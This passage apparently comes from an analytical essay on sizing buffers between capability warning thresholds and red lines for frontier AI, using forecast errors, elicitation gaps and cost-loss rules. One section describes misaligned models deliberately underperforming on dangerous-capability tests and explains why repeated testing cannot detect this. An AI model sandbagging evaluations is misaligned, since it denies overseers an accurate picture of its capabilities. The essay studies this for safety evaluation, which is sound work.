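Even after an acceleration, the new pace is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data only, predicted scores up to a year ahead, then added the next observation and repeated the process. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

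Several other curves fit almost as well, so the analysts could not determine a precise growth rate. The range matters for a buffer because, if the old pace was 4.5 points a year, growth at triple that pace would be about 2.3 points ahead of growth at double the pace after six months, and 4.5 points ahead after a year. The regression formula does not account for this difference.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. A red line for biology might therefore need its own trend.

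Loss has had the most dramatic change of pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's published figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A buffer sized for six months at the old pace would be 0.011, which would last less than four weeks at the new pace. Going from o3's level of about 0.90 to 0.70 would take OpenAI around nine years at the old pace and about 15 months at the new one.

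It is not clear how much of this reflects a change in capability. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Those models are 26 points apart on Epoch's index. The post also reports researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small set of test data.

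The acceleration of 2026 doesn't appear in two capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing more text before they answer. A developer using loss would have needed a much wider buffer in 2026, while one using an index might have seen no reason to change its buffer.

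### Forecasts of particular tests

To forecast scores on a single benchmark accurately, forecasters have to estimate both the trend and the amount of elicitation correctly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by testing them on past models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training computation. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating from human comparisons of chatbots, and then converted it into a benchmark score.

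Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for the top score at the start of 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The lower forecast, 54%, assumed little work on prompts and tools, while the higher one, 87%, assumed that developers had optimized them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the higher forecast was about 6 points too high and the lower one about 27 points too low.

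Opus 4.5 is a somewhat unfair test of the lower forecast, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to get a good score. But a developer who had used that forecast to set a warning threshold would have needed a buffer of 27 percentage points, while one who had used the optimized forecast would have needed no buffer.

Some forecasts overestimate capabilities, which can cause false alarms. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from Epoch's index with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold error is about five doublings, or roughly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

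Real research is messier than a benchmark task, so part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. The gap matters most when a red line is defined by real work, such as replacing a company's researchers, but the warning threshold is a benchmark score.

### Sudden jumps

Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a model scoring well above its developer's own trend. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, that rose 13.6 index points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about 1.0 point above it, which is less than one month of progress and within the usual scatter.

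A 2-point buffer would have been ample for Opus 4.7 but far too small for Mythos Preview. A developer might have been able to tell in advance which model needed the wider buffer, because Opus 4.7 was an upgrade to an existing family of models and Mythos Preview began a new one. o1 was also among the first models of a new kind. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases are exchangeable with past ones, and nobody should have expected Mythos Preview or o1 to be exchangeable with earlier models.

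This suggests two buffers. For a routine upgrade, ordinary forecast errors are a reasonable guide. For a new family or a new training method, the developer should add an allowance based on past jumps, which were about 6 points for Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index and 10 for o1 on Epoch's. Two jumps are too few to estimate a probability, and they stand out partly because they were large. It would be more honest to treat the larger one as a bounding value, as nuclear engineers do when they lack data, than to call it a 1% buffer.

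It takes several more models to tell whether a jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic estimated the new pace at 1.86 times the old one when it placed the change at Opus 4.5, and at 4.28 times when it placed the change at Opus 4.6. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR argued against a jump alone in its assessment later in the year. After redrawing METR's graph of Anthropic's index, dprkay found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well.

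The difference between a single jump and a faster pace matters more the further ahead a developer forecasts. After a single jump, the old trend line stays about 6 points too low. If the pace has instead risen from 13.6 points a year to 29, the faster pace that dprkay cites, the old line is 7.7 points too low after six months and 15.4 after a year. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is closer to the truth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

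On some tests, scores can jump from one end of the scale to the other between successive models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for models to attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave Astra extra initial access, so the result probably overstates what it could do against a well-defended company.

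If the red line had been the ability to compromise this network, no buffer in success rates would have worked, because the previous model scored zero, which is below any warning threshold a designer could choose. Scores can jump like this without a large change in underlying ability. If an attack takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 95% of attempts.

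A designer can get around this by counting how many steps a model completes, or by setting the warning threshold on an easier test. The institute also had a small, weakly defended network, which no model had beaten until Mythos Preview did in April 2026. A developer that used the small network as its warning threshold for the hard one would have had less than eight months to prepare.

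## What must the buffer cover besides forecast error?

A developer with a perfect forecast of its next model would still need a buffer. Capability grows between tests and while people respond to one, and testers rarely draw out everything a model can do. For a measured trigger, the buffer is therefore:

b = g + d + e + z × sigma

Here g is growth between tests, d is growth while testers finish their work and engineers complete the safeguards, and e is the ability the testers failed to draw out. On a logarithmic scale of effective compute, these parts add, so the corresponding ratios multiply.

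### Growth between tests

Anthropic's 2023 figures were a sixfold buffer and a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so growth between tests can leave a factor of only 1.5 before the red line. If effective compute grows by a further factor of 1.2 while the tests run, only 1.25 remains to cover weak elicitation and all measurement error.

Most cases are better than this. The first test above the warning threshold, A, could find the model anywhere between A and 4A. If every position on the logarithmic scale is equally likely, the typical model is at 2A, which leaves a factor of three before the red line. If testing uses up 1.2x and weak elicitation hides another 2x, the developer needs a factor of 2.4. A model found above 2.5A has less than that left, so a sixfold buffer would fail about a third of the time even with no random error.

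### How long does a sixfold buffer last?

To convert the buffer into time, a designer needs to know how fast effective compute grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models on one capability scale and measured how capability rose with training compute within three families of Llama models. Its central estimate was that each year developers needed about one-sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. With no added hardware, a sixfold buffer therefore lasts about one year, and the factor of 1.5 lasts less than three months.

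But frontier developers also add hardware. On the same scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and multiplying training compute by 2.7 (one natural-log unit) adds 0.168 units. A year's improvement is therefore equivalent to about 3.3 natural-log units, or about 26x growth in effective compute.

| Assumed growth in effective compute | 6x lasts | 4x lasts | 1.5x lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
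| 1.9x a year (small experiments) | 34 months | 26 months | 7.7 months |
| 6x a year (better methods only) | 12 months | 9.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 26x a year (better methods and more hardware) | 6.6 months | 5.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 50x a year (top of the range for better methods) | 5.5 months | 4.3 months | 1.2 months |

Ho and colleagues' estimates of yearly progress from better methods run from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. The range is wide because the Llama families gave very different slopes.

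The slowest pace in the table comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is 44x in six years, or about 1.9x a year.

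This is probably too slow for a frontier developer. Patel and Han looked only at pretraining, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a new model design gives a 1.1x improvement at 10^20 operations and a 4x improvement at 10^25. A designer worried about misses should use one of the faster rows.

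### Growth during testing and preparation

At a growth rate of 6x a year, an allowance of 1.2x covers about five weeks, which is enough for a month of testing but not for building safeguards. If better security takes six months and training continues in the meantime, the allowance has to be 2.4x at that growth rate, or 5.1x if growth is 26x a year.

A developer that stops training at the warning can leave most of this out, because the model doesn't improve during the pause. A developer that has promised to strengthen its safeguards while training continues therefore needs a wider buffer than one that has promised to pause. The one that pauses still needs some buffer, because researchers may find better methods in the meantime, so the first run afterwards could make a larger jump than usual. Customers can also keep improving what they get out of models already on sale.

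### Ability that the testers failed to draw out

The best-known figures for e are now dated. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on techniques such as web browsing, step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of many answers, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training computation more than 5x, and some more than 20x, while the fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. In one case, researchers trained a checker to pick the best of 100 answers to mathematics problems. A small model with the checker outperformed a model trained with about 26 times as much computation, and creating the checker took about 0.05%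 of the computation used in the original training.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and warned that researchers may have picked benchmarks that made their techniques look good. Many of the gains applied to a single kind of task. The gains probably don't multiply, so two techniques worth 5x each may give much less than 25x together. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use have since become routine, so a competent tester's results today already include much of the gain this survey reported.

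Ho and colleagues' capability scores for later models can be converted in a similar way. Dividing the gap between two scores by 0.168 gives the natural logarithm of the equivalent increase in training computation. The two models in each pair below had almost the same pretraining loss, according to Kaplan, so most of the improvement came after pretraining.

| Earlier model | Later model | Equivalent increase in training computation | Range across the Llama families |
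|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 2.6x | 2.2x to 3.8x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11x | 8x to 30x |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 21x | 13x to 70x |
| GPT-4o | o3 | 82x | 40x to 480x |

These numbers are rough because the slope comes from older Llama models, and they include more than elicitation in the narrow sense. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, and a thief with a copy of GPT-4o's weights could not easily have repeated that training. The table is a better guide to what a developer would miss by testing a model after pretraining and not again.

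The evidence for finished models is thinner but points the same way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR result in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version on certain agentic tasks. A tester who uses last year's tools on this year's model may therefore see little of the improvement.

In 2023, Anthropic raised two other problems that can add to e. A model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task that it could do, and a half-trained model may score badly because it hasn't yet had its final fine-tuning. Testers can reduce both errors by removing the refusals and fine-tuning the half-trained model before testing.

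The allowance should not count the same ability twice. In 2024, Google defined a model's capabilities to include the results of any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). If testers manage to include all that, e only has to cover techniques nobody foresaw. Anthropic's 1% rule likewise counted only techniques known to the company at the time.

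### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may also hide some of its ability. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, might be aware enough to conceal its capabilities in some tests. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reports that Apollo Research had already observed models strategically underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities.

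Repeating the test doesn't fix this. If h is the hidden ability, then:

measured ability = true ability − h + random error

Averaging n independent tests divides the typical random error by √n, but it doesn't reduce h, which is the same in every test. Suppose a model hides half of its effective compute and a single test has a random error of 0.4 in natural logarithms. After one test, the 95% interval runs from 23% to 110% of the true value, so it includes the true value. After sixteen tests, the interval narrows to between 41% and 61% and excludes the true value, so the testers are more confident in an estimate that is too low.

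A fixed allowance covers h only if there is a limit to how much a model hides. A model that recognises the test and knows where A is could score just below A, however low the developer sets it. The developer then needs evidence that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Such evidence can justify leaving h out of the buffer for one model, but it doesn't give a value for h.

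### Adding the parts

The inputs in this example are invented. A developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute grows by another 1.2x during testing, and the developer allows 2x for weak elicitation. It also faces two independent random errors, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 in natural logarithms. The root-sum-of-squares rule that nuclear engineers use combines these into a standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer tolerates a 5% chance of a miss, it multiplies that standard deviation by 1.645.

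| Part | Ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 4x | 1.39 |
| Growth during testing | 1.2x | 0.18 |
| Weak elicitation | 2x | 0.69 |
| Random error (1.645 × 0.5) | 2.3x | 0.82 |
| Total buffer | about 22x | 3.08 |

A 22x buffer lasts about 21 months at 6x growth a year and about 11 months at 26x. If the two random errors had a common cause and pushed in the same direction, they would add up to 0.7 and the buffer would be about 30x.

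Random error accounts for only about a quarter of the buffer on a logarithmic scale, although most of the statistics deal with it. Growth between tests accounts for almost half. Even with perfect measurement, the developer would need a buffer of 9.6x.

The 22x buffer is cautious in one respect, because it is sized for the worst case, in which the model was just under A at the previous test. If the model's position is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the average chance of a miss is about 0.8%. A designer willing to accept a 5% chance on average, rather than in the worst case, could use about 14x. With the same inputs, Anthropic's sixfold buffer would fail about 37% of the time.

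The total is very sensitive to e. Raising e from 2x to 11x, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a buffer of about 120x, which would trigger a warning years early at some of the slower growth rates. Developers are unlikely to accept that. It makes more sense to shrink e by testing again after reinforcement learning and giving testers the best tools available.

### Gaps in the tests

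All of this assumes that the testers have a suitable test at every level of danger near the line. Bova and colleagues modelled what happens when they don't. In their model, danger is measured on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in the examples. Each test is for one level of danger, and the testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss an ability but never give false positives, so the estimate is either right or too low.

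How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, k, which is the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. If k is the same everywhere, the chance that the estimate is more than x units too low is:

P(shortfall > x) = exp(−k × x)

The average shortfall starts small and settles at 1/k. Bova and colleagues put the danger threshold at 5 and let danger rise by one unit per time step. Their results correspond to k = 2 for good tests and k = 0.5 for weak ones. They also cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6 to model a case where nobody had funded harder tests.

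| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when they do detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Good up to level 6, then very weak | 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The delay in the last row leaves out the 41% of cases in which nobody ever notices, which is the only reason it looks shorter than the delay for tests that are weak throughout. Where part of the scale has no tests, the shortfall grows by one unit for every unit of progress, and the chance of detection doesn't rise until the model reaches the tests beyond the gap.

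Bova and colleagues note that a lower threshold gives testers more chances to catch the crossing. Their formula also yields a buffer, although they don't calculate one:

b = ln(1/alpha) / k + the length of any gap inside the buffer

At an alpha of 5%, the buffer must be 1.5 units with good tests and 6 units with weak ones. Six units is more than the distance from zero to the threshold, so the only solution for weak tests is to improve them.

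These numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues could not work out k for any real set of tests, and real tests do produce false positives. They recommend splitting the testing budget between tests built around today's models and tests at the red line. Developers who build only the first kind fall further behind as capability grows, while those who build only the second cannot see the trend towards the red line. Bova and colleagues also expect competition to reduce spending on new tests, in which case estimates could look accurate for years and then fail just past the threshold.

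### When more frequent tests help

Testing more often shrinks g and nothing else. With the other invented inputs unchanged, the buffer falls as follows:

| Growth between tests | Buffer needed |
|---|---|
| 4x | 22x |
| 2x | 11x |
| 1.5x | 8.2x |
| Almost none | 5.5x |

The first halving of the interval shrinks the buffer a lot, but later ones shrink it less because weak elicitation, random error and the testing time itself remain. Rushed testing can also cancel the benefit. If halving the interval from 4x to 2x leaves so little time for elicitation that the elicitation allowance doubles from 2x to 4x, the buffer is 22x again. Running the same tests more often also doesn't help if they miss an ability. In Bova and colleagues' model, a test that has missed an ability will miss it again, so only new tests add information.

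Frequent tests also do little to reduce a jump between one model and the next. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance as well as a faster trend. The step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth about 21x by the conversion above. A developer that tested only before and after the reinforcement learning would therefore have had a g of about 21x, even if the two tests were a week apart. Tests during that stage of training would have divided the jump into smaller steps.

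A change in pace matters most for developers that test at fixed time intervals. At 6x a year, effective compute grows 1.6x in three months. If the pace doubles on the logarithmic scale, to 36x a year, it grows 2.4x in that time. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method usually took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, it measured the 2024 acceleration at 1.95 times, just short of the twofold increase that counted as a detection, so a developer relying on it would have kept its old schedule.

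Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up sevenfold in 2026. If growth in effective compute sped up as much, a developer that tests every three months would have to test every 13 days to keep g the same. A full assessment takes about a month, so the developer would need a wider buffer or slower training.

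## How should false alarms be weighed against misses?

All the buffer calculations need a value for alpha, the tolerated miss probability, which statisticians often set at 5% mainly out of habit. To choose alpha deliberately, a designer has to weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have had a rule for this since the early twentieth century. Suppose a road crew can grit a road at a cost of C, and will suffer a loss of L if it does nothing and ice forms. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers only the nights when the probability of ice is some value q. Gritting costs C on every one of them. Doing nothing costs L on the nights when ice forms, or qL on average. The crew should therefore grit when:

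qL > C, or q > C/L

Suppose halting a run costs an AI developer C, and crossing the red line, R, unprepared carries an expected loss of L. The developer should halt when the chance of crossing exceeds the cost-loss ratio, C/L. Alpha is the chance of crossing at the warning threshold, A, so alpha equals C/L.

L is the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that an unprepared crossing causes one. Many such crossings might do no damage, for example because nobody misuses the model before the safeguards are ready. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a halt, and one unprepared crossing in ten would cause a catastrophe, L is 100C and alpha is 1%. Leaving out the one-in-ten probability would put alpha at 0.1%.

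The earlier example of three planned models, with forecasts of 88, 92 and 96 and a red line at 100, gave fifteen equally likely cases. The table shows each buffer's total loss over all fifteen, in units of C.

| Buffer | Halts | Misses | Cost if L = 2C | Cost if L = 4C | Cost if L = 10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 5 points | 5 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 points | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
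| 15 points | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The buffer that minimizes losses is 2 points when L is 2C, 5 points when L is 4C and 10 points when L is 10C. The rule gives the same answers. The model with a forecast of 92 has a 20% chance of crossing the red line and the one with a forecast of 96 has a 40% chance, so a developer with a ratio of 1/4 should halt only the model at 96.

Choosing an alpha implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A 5% tolerance makes sense if an unprepared crossing is 20 times as bad as a halt. The 45% cap for Pacific groundfish implies that a year of overfishing is only about 2.2 times as bad as an unnecessary cut in the catch.

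Richardson lists ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. Most of these decisions involve ordinary business losses, so the ratio for a catastrophic red line is probably lower.

The threshold, alpha, is higher if halting prevents only part of the loss. The developer should then divide C by the part prevented, so a halt that prevents half of L doubles alpha. Risk aversion lowers the threshold. A developer who would rather accept a certain small loss than risk a very large one should act at a probability below C/L.

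The ratio also depends on whose losses the designer counts. A developer bears much of the cost of a halt, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the developer counts only a tenth of L, its alpha is ten times too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for this reason that regulators have better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

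### Why a yes-or-no forecast is not enough

To apply the rule, a developer needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 1% of the models given a 1% chance of crossing should cross. Richardson tested a single yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. It had no value for users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2, because it missed too many wet days. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each user could choose the probability at which to act. A developer with a ratio of 1/100 likewise gains little from an expert's opinion that the next model "won't cross".

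A developer with no useful forecast must rely on how often models cross R in general. If one planned run in twenty would cross R and the ratio is 1/100, halting every run minimizes expected loss. In that situation, training is reasonable only if the developer has a good forecast.

### Forecasting a quantile instead of the average

Economists reached a similar result by asking which single number a forecaster should report when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Clive Granger showed in 1969 that, if errors follow a bell curve, the best forecast is the average plus a constant. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) extends this to cases where the uncertainty changes over time.

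Suppose every point by which a model beats its forecast costs a, and every point by which it falls short costs b. Raising the forecast slightly saves a if the model turns out stronger than forecast and costs b if it turns out weaker. The best forecast is where these effects balance. If F is the probability that the model's score is no higher than the forecast, this happens when:

F = a / (a + b)

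If overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, the best forecast is the median. If underestimates are 99 times as harmful, the best forecast is the 99th percentile. This holds for any distribution of errors.

The cost-loss rule also gives a quantile. A needless halt wastes C, and a miss loses L − C more than halting would have. Setting b to C and a to L − C gives F = 1 − C/L. This is the same quantile rule that avoids the problem of uneven capability scales, with alpha set to C/L.

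The right buffer changes with the uncertainty, by an amount that depends on how harm grows past the red line. Christoffersen and Diebold also work through a case where the harm from an underestimate rises roughly exponentially with the size of the error. For a bell curve, the best adjustment is then proportional to the variance, sigma squared. Suppose the buffer is 9.3 points when sigma is 4, whether harm rises linearly or exponentially. If sigma doubles to 8, the buffer grows to 18.6 points in the linear case and 37.2 points in the exponential case.

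The simple cost-loss rule assigns the same loss, L, to a model one point past R and a model twenty points past it. If the second is far more dangerous, a designer who keeps the same L as forecasts become less certain will set the buffer too narrow.

### Heavy tails

The table below gives the buffer for three cost-loss ratios, in multiples of sigma. It compares a bell curve to a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme errors much more often. For the t-distribution, sigma is the scale parameter. The last column shows the result of assuming a bell curve when the errors follow the t-distribution.

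| Cost-loss ratio | Bell curve | t-distribution | Actual chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 14.5% |
| 1/100 | 2.33 | 4.54 | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 3.09 | 10.2 | 2.7% |

With a sigma of 4 points and a ratio of 1/1000, the buffer is 12.4 points for the bell curve and 40.9 for the t-distribution. If the t-distribution is correct, a designer who used 12.4 would accept a 2.7% chance of a loss as bad as 1,000 halts, so the expected loss from training a model just below the threshold would equal 27 halts.

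At low ratios, the shape of the tail can matter more than the exact ratio. Under a bell curve, lowering the ratio from 1/100 to 1/1000 widens the buffer by only a third, whereas switching to the heavier tail at 1/1000 more than triples it. The tail matters much less at 1/10. If the tail is heavy, the exact ratio also matters, because the buffer more than doubles between 1/100 and 1/1000.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of units. This t-distribution has a standard deviation 1.73 times its scale, so it is wider overall as well as heavier in the tail. If both distributions have the same standard deviation, the t-distribution's multipliers fall to 0.95, 2.62 and 5.90. The heavy-tailed buffer is then the narrower of the two at 1/10, but still almost twice as wide at 1/1000.

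The wider comparison applies to a developer with only four past errors, because the buffer formula then uses this t-distribution even if the errors follow a perfect bell curve. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) likewise argues that, for disasters in general, people who don't know how wide a distribution is should act as if its tails were heavier.

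Weather centres can study rare outcomes by running their models many times from slightly different starting points. For an event that happens once in a hundred cases, Richardson found that several hundred runs could benefit users whose cost of taking precautions is low relative to the loss they would prevent. An AI developer cannot add to its short record of forecast errors in this way.

### Setting a fixed limit on risk

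Often nobody can estimate L with any confidence. Many industries set a maximum acceptable risk instead of calculating L for each decision. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

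To turn a yearly limit into a buffer, a developer also needs the chance that an unprepared crossing causes the harm and the number of decisions it makes each year:

alpha = yearly limit / (chance of harm given a crossing × decisions per year)

Suppose a regulator limits the chance of an AI catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year, one in ten unprepared crossings would cause a catastrophe, and the developer plans four runs a year. Alpha, the allowed chance of an unprepared crossing per run, is then 0.025%. With a sigma of 4 points, the buffer is 13.9 points under a bell curve and 65 points under the heavy-tailed t-distribution. A limit of 1 in a million raises these buffers to 18.3 and about 300 points. A 300-point buffer would stop every run, so the developer would have to prove that its forecast errors have lighter tails or finish its safeguards first.

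The best argument for fixed limits is that people set them before they know which decision they will affect. A company that has just trained an expensive model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. They suggest having different outside assessors estimate separate steps on the path to harm, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

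Choosing the limit is also difficult. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Under Dutch nuclear rules, the acceptable probability falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, so one large accident counts as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on a limit alone. They would use the limit as one consideration in setting capability thresholds. That seems right, since the formula still requires the chance that a crossing leads to harm, which is one of the two numbers that make L so hard to estimate.

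### Minimising the worst regret

A developer can also use the minimax regret rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in hindsight. A needless halt has a regret of C, and a miss has a regret of L − C. Under this rule, the developer should halt whenever L is more than 2C and the model could cross the red line.

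One approach is to make the buffer large enough to cover the largest forecast error that anyone considers possible, regardless of how likely a crossing is. Nuclear engineers use the same kind of bounding value when they lack data. If the largest possible error is 15 points, the buffer is also 15 points.

A milder version keeps the probability of crossing, q, and treats only L as unknown. Suppose experts agree that L is somewhere between L₁ and L₂. The most a developer can regret halting is C − qL₁, which happens if the loss is at the low end. The most it can regret training is qL₂ − C. These are equal when:

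q = 2C / (L₁ + L₂)

So the developer uses the ordinary cost-loss rule with L at the midpoint of its range. If L is between 10C and 1,000C, alpha is about 0.2%, and the buffer is 11.5 points under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.

This rule has an advantage over preparing for the worst because it counts a needless halt as a mistake. It also doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each value of L is. But the top of the range determines the answer. If one expert raises it to 10,000C, alpha falls to 0.02% and the buffer widens to 14.2 points, even if everyone else thinks such a loss is extremely unlikely.

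### Losses with no upper limit

Weitzman argues that the expected loss from some catastrophes may be infinite. An analyst calculates expected loss by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. If harms grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the total rises without limit as the analyst includes worse outcomes.

Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", there is no upper limit to what society should give up today to protect itself from disaster, unless something limits how bad the disaster can be. This is because people have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data, which gives the distribution a heavy tail. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of a little extra consumption in a ruined world rises exponentially. More data doesn't fix this, because no finite record contains enough extreme disasters to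 show how common they are.

An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming a worst possible outcome, but the answer then depends heavily on that assumption. In Weitzman's example, a society that values the survival of civilisation ten times as much should raise its worst case from a 99% fall in consumption to a 99.9% fall.

Weitzman was writing about climate change, but he lists "runaway computer systems" among a few other disasters that might be comparable. Taken literally, the theorem makes L infinite and C/L zero, so no buffer is wide enough. Weitzman doesn't go that far. He asks whether his own principle would "freeze all progress" and admits that nobody knows how much extra caution is justified. But he insists that a small, imprecise probability is not the same as zero, which is hard to dispute. A designer who leaves the worst outcomes out of L should have to explain why.

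Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that a total loss of consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million, and no real society behaves that way.

The theorem also requires a heavy enough tail. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that large ones were common, but not common enough for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. This evidence is weaker for AI because records of past disasters cannot include one that nobody survived.

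Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policy choice. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the decision, however bad they are. When sizing a buffer, this means counting only the harm that a halt would prevent.

Nordhaus suggests including rarer and rarer events to check whether the best policy converges. In an invented example, an unprepared crossing has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 100C, and each further step adds a worse outcome that is a tenth as likely. The table stops at the sixth step, a one-in-a-million chance, and assumes normally distributed forecast errors with a standard deviation of 4.

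| Growth in harm at each step | L after three steps | L after six steps | Alpha after six steps | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 17.5C | 19.7C | 5.1% | 6.5 points |
| 10x | 30C | 60C | 1.7% | 8.5 points |
| 20x | 70C | 630C | 0.16% | 11.8 points |

If harm grows fivefold at each step, L settles near 20C and the designer can safely ignore rarer outcomes. If it grows twentyfold, L keeps rising and the designer has to decide where the harm stops growing. The buffer is still less than twice as wide as in the first row. If forecast errors followed the heavy-tailed t-distribution, the buffer would be about 35 points instead of 11.8. Uncertainty about the harm therefore matters most when the forecasts are also unreliable.

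### Does a large enough loss mean never training?

Critics of this kind of calculation say anyone can justify stopping all AI development by making L big enough. How big L must be depends on how heavy the distribution's tail is. Under a bell curve, a model with a forecast 20 points below R and a sigma of 4 has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of crossing R, so L would have to be more than 3.5 million times C to justify a halt. Under the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance is 0.77%, and an L of 130C would be enough.

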